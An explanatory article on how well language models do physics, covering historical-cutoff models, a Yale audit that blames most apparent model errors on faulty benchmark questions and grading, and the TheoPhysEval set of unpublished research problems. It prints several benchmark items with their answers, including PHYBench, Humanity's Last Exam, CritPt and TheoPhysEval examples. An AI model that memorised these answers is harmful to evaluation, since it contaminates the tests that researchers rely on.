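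A more detailed plan, the Einstein Test, would work with any major discovery. An expert committee would pick one, assemble everything known before it, and describe the open problem of the time without hinting at the solution. The AI system could request experiments, and a team would supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. Access to experiments partly answers the objection that a model trained on text learns physics only from what other people have written.

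The choice of cutoff year greatly affects what the test measures. Zahavy dates the leap behind general relativity, the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, to 1907, when Einstein was writing a review of relativity. Einstein included the idea in that review, so a complete archive up to 1911 would contain it, and the model could read it instead of deriving it.

Much would still remain to be done. Einstein needed a theory in which gravity's own energy produces more gravity and which agrees with Newton's law where gravity is weak. The result was

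$$R_{ik}-\tfrac12\,g_{ik}R=-\kappa T_{ik}$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry in the nineteenth century. A 1911 cut-off would thus test whether a model can find the right mathematics for a physical idea in its training data, which is close to what Zahavy already considers plausible. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test whether the model can come up with that idea itself.

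The bending of starlight would make a good exam question for the 1911 model. In a paper of that year, Einstein used the equivalence of gravity and acceleration to calculate that light grazing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives

$$\frac{4GM}{c^2R}\approx1.75\text{ arcseconds}$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius and $c$ is the speed of light. The larger figure is about twice the earlier one because space is curved too. A model that answered 0.83 might only have read Einstein's paper or repeated its argument, whereas a derivation that led to 1.75 would go beyond anything in print at the time. Mercury's 43 arcseconds per century are less useful for this purpose, since astronomers had already published the number and a model could adjust a formula to fit it.

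### What existing historical models can do

Nobody has yet run such a test with a model comparable to today's best. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made an early attempt with GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's page for one version, he trained the model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning to train it to explain experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

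张 reports that when Hla described the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets, now called photons. But Einstein also gave the energy of each packet, $E=hf$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $f$ is the light's frequency. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts and a packet of red light about 1.8. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts, so even faint violet light frees electrons, while bright red light does not. The model's suggestion does not explain this, because without the formula, red pulses should work as well as violet ones.

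Most of the model's other answers failed. It wrote plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Hla also gave it the thought experiment that inspired general relativity, about a person in a lift, but the model did not produce the theory.

Two larger models have later cut-offs. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. TypewriterLM's training text stops at 1913. *A Language Model from 1913*, by TypewriterLM's developers Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), compares all three models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

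| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Training text | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 22 billion tokens | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the historical models, because the questions use modern language and sometimes require modern knowledge. But a model that does no better than chance on school science is very unlikely to discover relativity, so we can infer little from GPT-1900's failures about what a capable model would do with the same evidence.

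Making these models much bigger would not solve the problem, because there is too little old text. Leading models today train on many trillions of tokens. TypewriterLM trained on 54 billion, repeated about two and a half times, and only 70 million of those tokens, or 0.13%, came from its collection of scientific papers. Some of the books in its training data are also about science, but all the text is in English, and Einstein published his 1905 papers in German. Hla's models are also limited by a short context. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* gives the context length of one version as 2,048 tokens, so the question and all the reasoning must fit in a few pages.

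Later knowledge also gets into historical training data. Libraries stamp and catalogue old books, editors add notes to them, and some carry the wrong date. Talkie could name the US president of 1936, six years after its text was supposed to end, and according to 张 it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s. Later knowledge can also enter when a raw language model is trained to answer questions, because modern people or models usually write the examples. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues took the answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

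They also measured the probability that the models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it was lower for events after the cut-off. This suggests that the training text as a whole contains little later material. But a single misdated chapter on relativity would hardly affect such an average, and it could invalidate the 1911 test.

### Hindsight in the questions

Even if the training data contains no later physics, the person who writes the prompt knows what was discovered and can give hints. Physicists around 1900 had many unexplained results and could not tell which ones mattered. Someone who presents the photoelectric effect as a contradiction in the prompt has already picked one that does. The lift is a stronger hint, because telling a model that somebody in a closed lift cannot tell acceleration from gravity gives it the insight that Zahavy thinks a language model could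 never have.

The evidence was also compatible with answers other than Einstein's. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink along their direction of travel by the factor $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 km/s, this shortens a ten-metre light path by about 50 nanometres, just enough to cancel the expected signal. Special relativity contains the same factor but explains it without an ether. If a model with a training cut-off of 1900 proposed Lorentz's contraction, it would be reasoning as well as a leading physicist of the day, but an examiner looking for relativity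 might mark it wrong.

Researchers can also introduce hindsight when they select answers. If a model makes hundreds of guesses about light, one will probably sound like quantum theory, and only a reader who already knows the theory can pick it out. The remark about separate pulses may have been selected this way. A fair test would require the model to choose its own best answer and derive a number from it that researchers can check.

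If a model passed under those conditions with a cut-off before 1907, the claim that language models cannot make such leaps would be wrong. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the best of several known explanations, but distinguishes this from inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration had already been put into words by 1911, so sceptics could still defend the claim if a model passed with a cut-off in that year.

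If a model trained only on data up to 1911 failed to find general relativity, that would mean less than a success. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same journals and did not find the theory, though most of them could reason about physics. Failures with invented laws are more informative, because researchers can give those tests to the strongest current models, repeat them in new worlds and see at which step the reasoning goes wrong. However, passing a test with invented laws is less impressive than passing a historical one, because the designers wrote the law in advance, usually as a variation on a known law, so the agent needs no concept that they did not already have.

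Unsolved problems avoid leakage because the training data cannot contain a known answer. In May 2026 an AI system at OpenAI disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who has studied what orbit models learn, called this a real conceptual advance, 张 reports. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, although it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

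## Physics examinations and the errors found in them

Much of the public evidence on how well language models do physics comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to compare models. Most physics benchmarks have closed answers, meaning each question should have one correct result that a grader can compare with an answer key. Low scores on the harder sets suggested that even the best models struggled with advanced physics. In September 2026 a team led from Yale University published a check of those scores, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that most of the apparent mistakes they examined came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading.

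### From textbook exercises to research tasks

The team examined six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Source | Original grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 5,520 in English without images | Undergraduate exercises | Algebra software, with a language model as an optional second judge |
| PRISM-Physics | 1,401 | Existing advanced problems | Fixed rules |
| PHYBench | 500 | Problems from high-school to olympiad level | A program that measures how far one formula is from another |
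| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 230 | Experts, for the exam | A language model |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | Specialists in condensed matter theory, the study of solids and liquids | The creators' own program |
| CritPt | 70, plus a published example | Physicists' own research | Programs written for each type of answer |

UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench draw on publicly available material, so a model's training data may include some of their questions and solutions, a problem known as contamination. Experts wrote the other three sets from scratch to reduce this risk.

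Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects. Scale AI, the data company that created it with the Center for AI Safety, says nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers selected questions by trying them on six early models, including GPT-4o and o1, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

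Selecting questions that models get wrong makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Keeping only the questions they fail leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Expert review can remove some of the faulty questions, and Scale AI also paid people to report errors until March 2025.

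Of the six examinations, CritPt is the closest to research. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that more than 50 physicists wrote its problems, spending an average of over 40 hours on each full challenge. They compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up project for a new graduate student. Contributors avoided answers such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model might guess, and made sure nobody could find the answers by searching the web.

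The published example is about quantum computers, which store information in units called qubits. A gate that links two qubits goes wrong with probability $p$, in one of 15 equally likely ways. An easier sub-question asks how reliably a circuit makes two separate linked pairs. Three of the 15 errors leave a pair unchanged and 12 damage it, so a pair survives with probability $1-\frac{12}{15}p$, and both survive with probability

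$$\left(1-\frac{12}{15}p\right)^2$$

At an error rate of 1%, this is 98.4%. The full challenge adds a fifth qubit to detect errors, and the task is to calculate how reliable the circuit is when that qubit detects none. The answer contains a fraction with powers of $p$ up to the fifth and coefficients such as 2048/3375.

A model first writes its solution freely and then puts the final answer into a code template. A program checks numbers against tolerances set by experts, formulas with algebra software, and functions by running them on test inputs. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right.

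Zhu and colleagues keep the solutions to the 70 test challenges private. Their server accepts only complete sets of answers, at most ten times a day per account, and returns a single score. This helps prevent leaks, but it also makes grading errors hard to find, because outsiders cannot see which answers the server rejected.

### What researchers concluded from the early scores

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. These scores were low partly because the organisers had used all three models to select difficult questions.

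Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 5.7% on CritPt, and no other model scored above 2%. GPT-5 reached 10.6% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. Zhu and colleagues had also divided the challenges into smaller steps, and GPT-5 got 15.3% of these right without tools. Giving it the correct answer to each preceding step raised this only to 20.0%, so errors carried over from earlier steps were not the main reason for its failures.

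Zhu and colleagues concluded that language models were far from matching a junior researcher on unfamiliar research problems. They wrote that code helped a little but could not overcome "fundamental reasoning bottlenecks". They also thought that CritPt might remain difficult for new generations of models for a considerable time. Artificial Analysis then tested newer models on the same server, and The Decoder reported a best score of 9.1%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol reached 32.3%, apparently still failing about two-thirds of the challenges.

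### How the auditors classified errors

Ansari and colleagues asked why physicists who used these models in their work thought better of them than the scores suggested. To collect questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to fail, they tested it on all 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions, and random samples of 100 questions each from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. The model had up to five attempts at each question in the first two sets and one attempt at each in the others. The original graders rejected its answers to 250 of the 502 questions.

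Physics PhD students then labeled each rejection as a benchmark error, a grader error, or a model error. A benchmark error meant that the question or its answer key was faulty, for example because a necessary assumption was missing. If both were sound, the rejection was a grader error when the model's answer was correct and a model error when it was wrong.

The team used a different procedure for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark because it had no record of how the original graders had marked each answer. Specialists reviewed all 50 CMT questions and 56 of the 70 CritPt challenges, whether or not the model had solved them. They had no access to CritPt's official solutions, so they worked out their own.

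| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Across all six benchmarks, 19 of the 308 errors were therefore the model's. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports 12 of 250, which covers only the first four rows. That figure is easier to interpret because all 250 cases were answers that a grader had rejected. The larger total also includes 51 faulty questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and nobody knows how the original graders marked the model's answers to them.

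The auditors recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was faulty, even if the model had also made a mistake, so neither figure means that the model was right in all the other cases. They did confirm that the model's answer was correct in the 95 cases of grader error.

### A correct answer marked wrong

One of these cases is a PHYBench problem about four identical balls, each of weight $P$. Three lie on a smooth surface, touching one another, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. The fourth rests on top and pushes them apart. The task is to find the tension $T$ in the rope.

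The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so each line from the top centre to a lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is $\sqrt{2/3}$. The three lower balls together support the weight $P$, and each therefore pushes on the top ball with a force $N$ given by

$$3N\sqrt{\tfrac23}=P,\qquad N=\frac{P}{\sqrt6}$$

The top ball pushes back equally hard. The horizontal part of that push is $N/\sqrt3=P/(3\sqrt2)$, directed outward. The rope leaves each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, so it pulls the ball inward with a force $\sqrt3\,T$. Equating the two gives

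$$T=\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}$$

GPT-5.6-Sol answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt6}$, and the key had $\frac{\sqrt6}{18}P$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by $\sqrt6$ shows that the two are equal, at about $0.136P$. The PHYBench grading program gave the model zero points, although it was supposed to give partial credit for formulas that were only close to the key.

PRISM-Physics had a similar problem. One question is about a diver who falls from a ten-metre board and slows down in the water. The grader marked the model's whole answer wrong, although its formulas agreed with the key and its numbers were correct. The model found that the diver hits the water at 14 m/s after 1.43 seconds and has slowed to a tenth of that speed at a depth of 5.76 metres.

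### Faulty questions and how the auditors repaired them

Some answer keys contained wrong physics. One UGPhysics question concerns a weight on a spring slowed by friction. It asks whether the weight can ever return to its resting position sooner with less friction than the critical amount, the least that prevents it from swinging past. The key's answer was no, but a weight with less friction can reach that position sooner and then overshoot. Critical friction gives the fastest return only if overshooting is not allowed, a condition the question left out.

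Other keys contained slips in arithmetic. A question from Humanity's Last Exam concerns two observers in relative motion who look at four distant stars. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between stars $i$ and $j$, the first observer sees six equal angles. The second sees an angle of 90° between stars 1 and 2 and of 135° between stars 2 and 3. In relativity, the ratio

$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{12})(1-\cos\theta_{34})}{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}$$

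is the same for both observers. It equals 1 for the first, so it must equal 1 for the second, and therefore

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}=\frac{1-\cos90^\circ}{1-\cos135^\circ}=2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$$

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The key had $-\sqrt2$, which is impossible because $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative.

A wrong answer key like this one is also a small test for contamination, because a model that had memorised the published answers would have written $-\sqrt2$. A different answer is good evidence that the model had not memorised the key to that question. It cannot rule out memorisation elsewhere, especially in the sets built from textbooks, where a model could have learned a correct solution from the original book.

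The auditors removed the faulty questions from the four larger benchmarks. They repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt. One CritPt challenge was to find the lowest energy of a grid of quantum magnets, but it didn't include the formula for the energy. Physicists describe such magnets with either of two sets of symbols, and each symbol in one set equals half its counterpart in the other. Because the energy involves products of two symbols, the two conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. The auditors added the formula and left the rest of the task unchanged.

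Another repair shows why this work needs judgement. A CMT question about quantum magnets asks which of four statements are true. The official answer was the first and third, while the model chose the first and second. The auditors found that the second statement was true under one added condition. The third was false as written, because a magnetic field aligns even distant magnets, so the quantity in the statement never falls to zero. The auditors replaced that quantity with a related one that does, which made the statement true, and the new key became the first three statements. If they had left the third statement unchanged, the model's original answer would have been correct.

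### Why the scores rose

After the corrections, the team tested the models again and used a language model to compare their answers with the answer keys. The team reported mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of questions that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol before | After, mean@4 | After, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
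| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

The News International compares the old CritPt score of about 32% with the new pass@4 of 94.4%. That exaggerates the change, because the old figure was an average over five attempts. The comparable new figure is 87.5%.

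The scores rose for different reasons. Removing 13 faulty questions from PHYBench could have raised the score from 26.5% to at most about 30%, even if the model had failed all of them, so nearly all of the increase must have come from better grading. The same is true of PRISM-Physics.

Better grading contributed little to the result on Humanity's Last Exam, where a language model had also done the original grading. The auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed all 86 in the run used to select them. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If all of these were among the remaining 116 questions, removing the other 86 would by itself have raised the score to 82%. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that the 86 questions were faulty. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often answered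 correctly and was marked wrong only because of an error in the answer key, so they weren't just removing hard questions.

On CMT-Benchmark, the team used the same grader before and after the revision and removed only one question, so the increase of 26 percentage points came mainly from the rewritten questions and corrected answer keys.

### The gap on CritPt

The repairs explain little of the rise on CritPt. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges before the auditors changed any of them, so roughly 50 of the 55 percentage points came from several differences in how the two groups tested the model.

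First, the auditors left out 14 of the 70 challenges because they lacked specialists in those fields. This cannot explain much, because a score of 32.3% on 70 challenges equals about 22.6 correct answers. Even if all of these were among the 56 reviewed challenges, the score on those would have been only about 40%.

Second, GPT-5.6-Sol had tools in the audit, but its earlier score came from Artificial Analysis, which tests models on the original CritPt without an agent harness. The tools probably helped, since they roughly doubled GPT-5's score in the original study. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without tools in either test.

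Much of the gap must therefore come from the answer keys and the grading. The official grading program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, as the PHYBench and PRISM-Physics graders did, or some official solutions may be wrong. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because CritPt's solutions and individual grades are private.

Models still fail some of the problems in the revised CritPt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 66.7%, while Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 28.2% without tools.

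### How reliable the audit is

Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed about 56 of them, or 29%. A third review settled each disagreement. Most disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, which does not affect the number of rejections blamed on the model. In 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. If all 22 had gone against the model, it would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or 14%, so the main finding does not depend on these cases.

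The reviewers of these four benchmarks also saw a preliminary AI-written review before they decided, and the specialists who worked on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark could use AI. The specialists had to verify the results themselves, but only one reviewed each problem. If an AI assistant made the same mistake as the tested model and the specialist missed it, the error would have entered the new answer key and counted in the model's favour. Nobody could compare the new CritPt keys with the official ones.

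The audit also missed some errors because, in the four larger benchmarks, the team did not review answers that the original grader had marked correct. A model that agreed with a wrong key therefore kept its point. Agents that the team allowed to search the web, such as Kimi K3, may also have had an advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions and answers are online.

Other groups have found similar problems. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, after which its Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. Anthropic was testing its own model and used different corrections and a different judge, so the close match with the Yale result is partly a coincidence. But both groups found that many questions needed correcting and that a leading model could solve most of the corrected set.

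### Mistakes the models did make

Even with the corrected scores, GPT-5.6-Sol gave an accepted answer in fewer than two of four attempts on 45 questions across the six benchmarks. Nineteen of these were from Humanity's Last Exam, where about a fifth of all the model's attempts still failed. Ansari and colleagues' claim that the best models now solve well-defined physics questions with near-perfect accuracy is therefore too strong for that exam. The researchers describe three patterns in the 45 questions.

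The model sometimes answers a related question instead of the one it was given. Particle physics calculations often use diagrams, each of which has a number called a symmetry factor. In one question, the model had to add three of these factors. In all four attempts, it correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then added their reciprocals, $\frac1{48}+\frac1{16}+\frac1{128}$, and got about 0.09. Physicists normally divide each diagram by its symmetry factor, so the model probably followed that procedure instead of the question.

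The model also overlooked cases that a question allows. A CMT question includes a claim that a certain material is superconducting, and the model accepted it all four times. But the question allows the rate at which electrons hop between atoms to be zero. In that case the electrons cannot move to carry a current, so the material is not superconducting, even if its electrons form the pairs that superconductivity requires. In a CritPt challenge, the model treated some quantities as real numbers when they could be complex, so it missed terms that can change the sign of the result.

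The model also applies valid results where they do not hold. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path until one of them hits the ground. In all four attempts at a question about such an explosion, the model assumed that the fragments' average landing position was where the intact projectile would have landed, which is true only if the fragments land at the same time.

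Suppose a projectile moving horizontally at 10 m/s splits into two equal halves 20 metres above the ground. One half starts upward at 10 m/s and the other downward at 10 m/s, and both keep their horizontal speed. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the intact projectile would have landed after 2 seconds, 20 metres further on. The lower half lands after 1.24 seconds at 12.4 metres, and the upper half after 3.24 seconds at 32.4 metres. The average of the two landing distances is 22.4 metres, compared with 20 metres for the intact projectile. The model could recall the law and do the algebra, but it made a mistake turning the situation into equations.

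A careful student might make any of these mistakes, and checking the answer against the question would catch many of them. But in 26 of the 45 cases, the model gave no accepted answer in four attempts, so trying again would often not have helped.

### Revised tests and newer models

CritPt now has a second version, CritPt v2, in which its creators and other physicists corrected errors, typos and statements that left out necessary information. According to Artificial Analysis, they also improved the grading in November 2026. Models can run code in this version but have no internet access. When it appeared, seven leading models each solved the same 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43%. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its overall ranking. The Humanity's Last Exam organisers have also revised their questions and published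 a cleaned set of 1,000, called HLE-Diamond.

Scores on the original CritPt have hardly moved. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, first with 35.7%, only about three points above GPT-5.6-Sol. Zhu and colleagues expected their test to stay hard for new models, and the original version has, but the audit suggests that much of its difficulty came from problems with the answer keys and the grading.

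All six benchmarks cover only questions that somebody has already made precise. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists who led the audit, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, The News International reports. He thinks interesting physics starts earlier, when physicists find something confusing and build a model to explain it. His team's agents have not fully solved any of the open problems in theoretical physics that the team gave them.

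## Unpublished research problems

Researchers can keep a test's answers out of a model's training data by writing problems whose answers nobody has published. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues released TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 such problems. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

### Fifty problems from working physicists

Each contributor had to supply a problem from current research with an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some used unpublished calculations from their notes. More often, they took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed some conditions so that the published answer no longer applied. The team estimates that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

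Solving the problems means extending known results with known techniques, which the team calls "turn-the-crank" research. Supervisors often give such exercises to new graduate students, and some of the results would be publishable. None of the problems is an important open problem, because the team advised contributors to publish important results directly.

One of the more accessible problems compares two models of a microbe whose population fluctuates at random. In both models the abundance $X$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A sample of volume $V$ contains no cells at all with probability $e^{-VX}$. The task is to find how much larger the sample must be in the second model than in the first for a 95% chance of detecting the microbe. In the first model, the long-run distribution of the abundance turns out to be $e^{-x}$, so the chance of missing the microbe is

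$$\int_0^\infty e^{-x}\,e^{-Vx}\,dx=\frac{1}{1+V}$$

This is 5% when $V=19$. In the second model, the distribution is approximately proportional to $x^{-0.41}e^{-x^2/6.8}$, which makes very low abundances more likely, and the sample has to be about 61. The answer is the ratio, 3.2. Each step is standard for a specialist, but nobody could guess the result. All five agents in the study solved this problem.

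Many of the contributors' answers were formulas. To avoid the kind of grading error that had lowered scores on several physics examinations, the team added numerical values to the questions and graded only the resulting numbers. Some of the added values were for quantities that don't affect the answer. The team also kept problems that agents could solve, so the set represents ordinary research calculations and not just those that current models can't solve.

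### Scores and costs

Each agent consisted of a model and a standard consumer harness, such as OpenAI's Codex. It received each problem without hints and worked on a modest virtual computer, with a limit of eight hours for most problems. The team ran each agent once with web search and once without, and the agents could write and run programs both times.

| Model | Solved with search | Solved without search | Average cost with search |
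|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

The last two are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM's cost is calculated at list prices, but the team paid less through a subscription. Astra processed about 37 million tokens for all 50 problems with search, while DeepSeek processed more than a billion.

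Models can give different answers to the same problem, so the results of a single run are somewhat uncertain. The three-problem gap between Astra and Opus could be due to chance. Luck is very unlikely to explain Astra's high score, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving each problem would solve at least 49 of 50 only about once in 5,000 tests.

### Working through the black-string problem

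One problem is to find the Page time of a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The string lies in a curved spacetime between two branes, where the spacetime ends. The Page time is when the entropy of the escaped radiation stops growing. Theorists calculate this entropy from the areas of two surfaces. One passes through the string's horizon and grows with time, while the other ends on a brane and keeps a constant area. The smaller area gives the entropy, so the Page time is when the growing area reaches the constant one. The prompt gives only the brane angles, the temperature and the surfaces to compare, so the reader must already know the rest.

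Chandra and colleagues expected a solution in four steps:

1. Find a 2020 paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions.
3. Write a program to solve them. Some terms become infinite at the ends of the range, so the program needs an approximation there. It then guesses a starting value, follows the solution to the other end, and adjusts the guess until the solution meets the required condition.
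4. Compare the two areas and find the time at which they are equal.

One of the 2020 paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. The team estimates that, before modern agents, only a few other experts could have done it, and it would have taken them several days.

The second step looks easy, but it affects every formula that follows. Up to a constant factor, the area of the surface that ends on a brane is

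$$A=\int\frac{1}{(u\sin\mu)^n}\sqrt{u^2+\frac{1}{h}\left(\frac{du}{d\mu}\right)^2}\,d\mu,\qquad h=1-u^n$$

Here $u$ is the distance from the line where the surface starts, in units that put the horizon at $u=1$, and $\mu$ is an angle. The exponent $n$ is 3 in five dimensions and 2 in four. At $u=0.5$, the factor $1/u^n$ is 4 in four dimensions, but the five-dimensional formula gives 8.

With web search, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the 2020 paper that hold only in five dimensions. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of shortest lines instead of the areas of smallest surfaces. Astra and Opus solved the problem both with and without search. The weaker agents mostly failed to adapt a known method to a new case, much as GPT-5.6-Sol did in the examination question about the exploding projectile.

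Opus made a similar mistake in a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, but only with search. It used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the prompt. GLM did better overall without search, mainly because with search it made an early sign error that led to wrong answers on four linked problems about electrons in atoms and solids.

### The equation nobody found

The one problem that no agent solved runs in the opposite direction. The agents received a plot of a curve and had to find a differential equation with a matching solution. The equation could contain at most five terms, round coefficients between −1000 and 1000, and no derivative of order higher than one. The team had drawn the curve from

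$$f'(t)=D^{1/5}f(t)-5\,D^{1/3}f(t)+500\,f(t-1)+550$$

The term $f(t-1)$ is the height of the curve one unit of time earlier. The operator $D^{1/5}$ is a fractional derivative, which roughly means that applying it five times gives the ordinary derivative. It depends on the curve's whole history since $t=0$, whereas an ordinary derivative is just the slope at one moment.

The last two terms, which are the largest, also cancel at first. The team set $f=-1.1$ for all times before zero, so during the first unit of time these terms add up to $500\times(-1.1)+550=0$. After $t=1$ they no longer cancel, and the curve suddenly begins to rise at a rate of about 550.

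A short program can calculate the curve from the equation. Finding the equation from the curve is an inverse problem, which means finding the cause of a known result. It requires choosing the kinds of terms and their coefficients, and five whole-number coefficients in the permitted range already allow about $3\times10^{16}$ combinations.

Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem may seem unfair, because many readers would not expect delays or fractional derivatives in a "differential equation". They kept it because physicists also must work backward from imprecise data and sometimes give up their first assumptions. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the plot well. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed both delays and fractional derivatives, but it did not search thoroughly for the numbers.

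Failing a single trick question is weak evidence of a general weakness, but it matches the results of DiscoverPhysics, in which agents consistently failed to find hidden influences on the motion of simulated bodies. Most of the other 49 problems start from a known theory or known equations, so Astra's 98% mainly measures its ability to derive and calculate, and much less its ability to infer an unknown law.

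### When the expert was wrong

At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. Chandra and colleagues asked the contributors to check these cases, and the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each case.

These corrections are probably sound, but they can only have raised Astra's score. If an agent had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have matched the key and nobody would have had a reason to check it. The team also found that two prompts left some conventions unspecified, and accepted the ones the agents had chosen.

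Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems. Those conversations could have ended up in training data, so the team cannot rule out that a model was trained on part of a solution.

### How much of the literature the models remember

Web search made little difference. The five agents together solved 177 of 250 problems with it and 174 without it. Results on individual problems changed more than the totals did. For example, DeepSeek solved six problems only with search and four others only without it. Chance could account for many of these changes, since each agent tried each problem only once with search and once without.

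Many of the problems require detailed formulas from research papers, and the prompts usually did not include them. An agent without search could rederive some of these formulas, but that cannot explain every success. One problem, about an object in string theory that resembles a black hole, uses notation from a 2016 paper without explaining it. A human would have to read the paper to learn what the letters mean, but Astra and Opus solved the problem without search. Chandra and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

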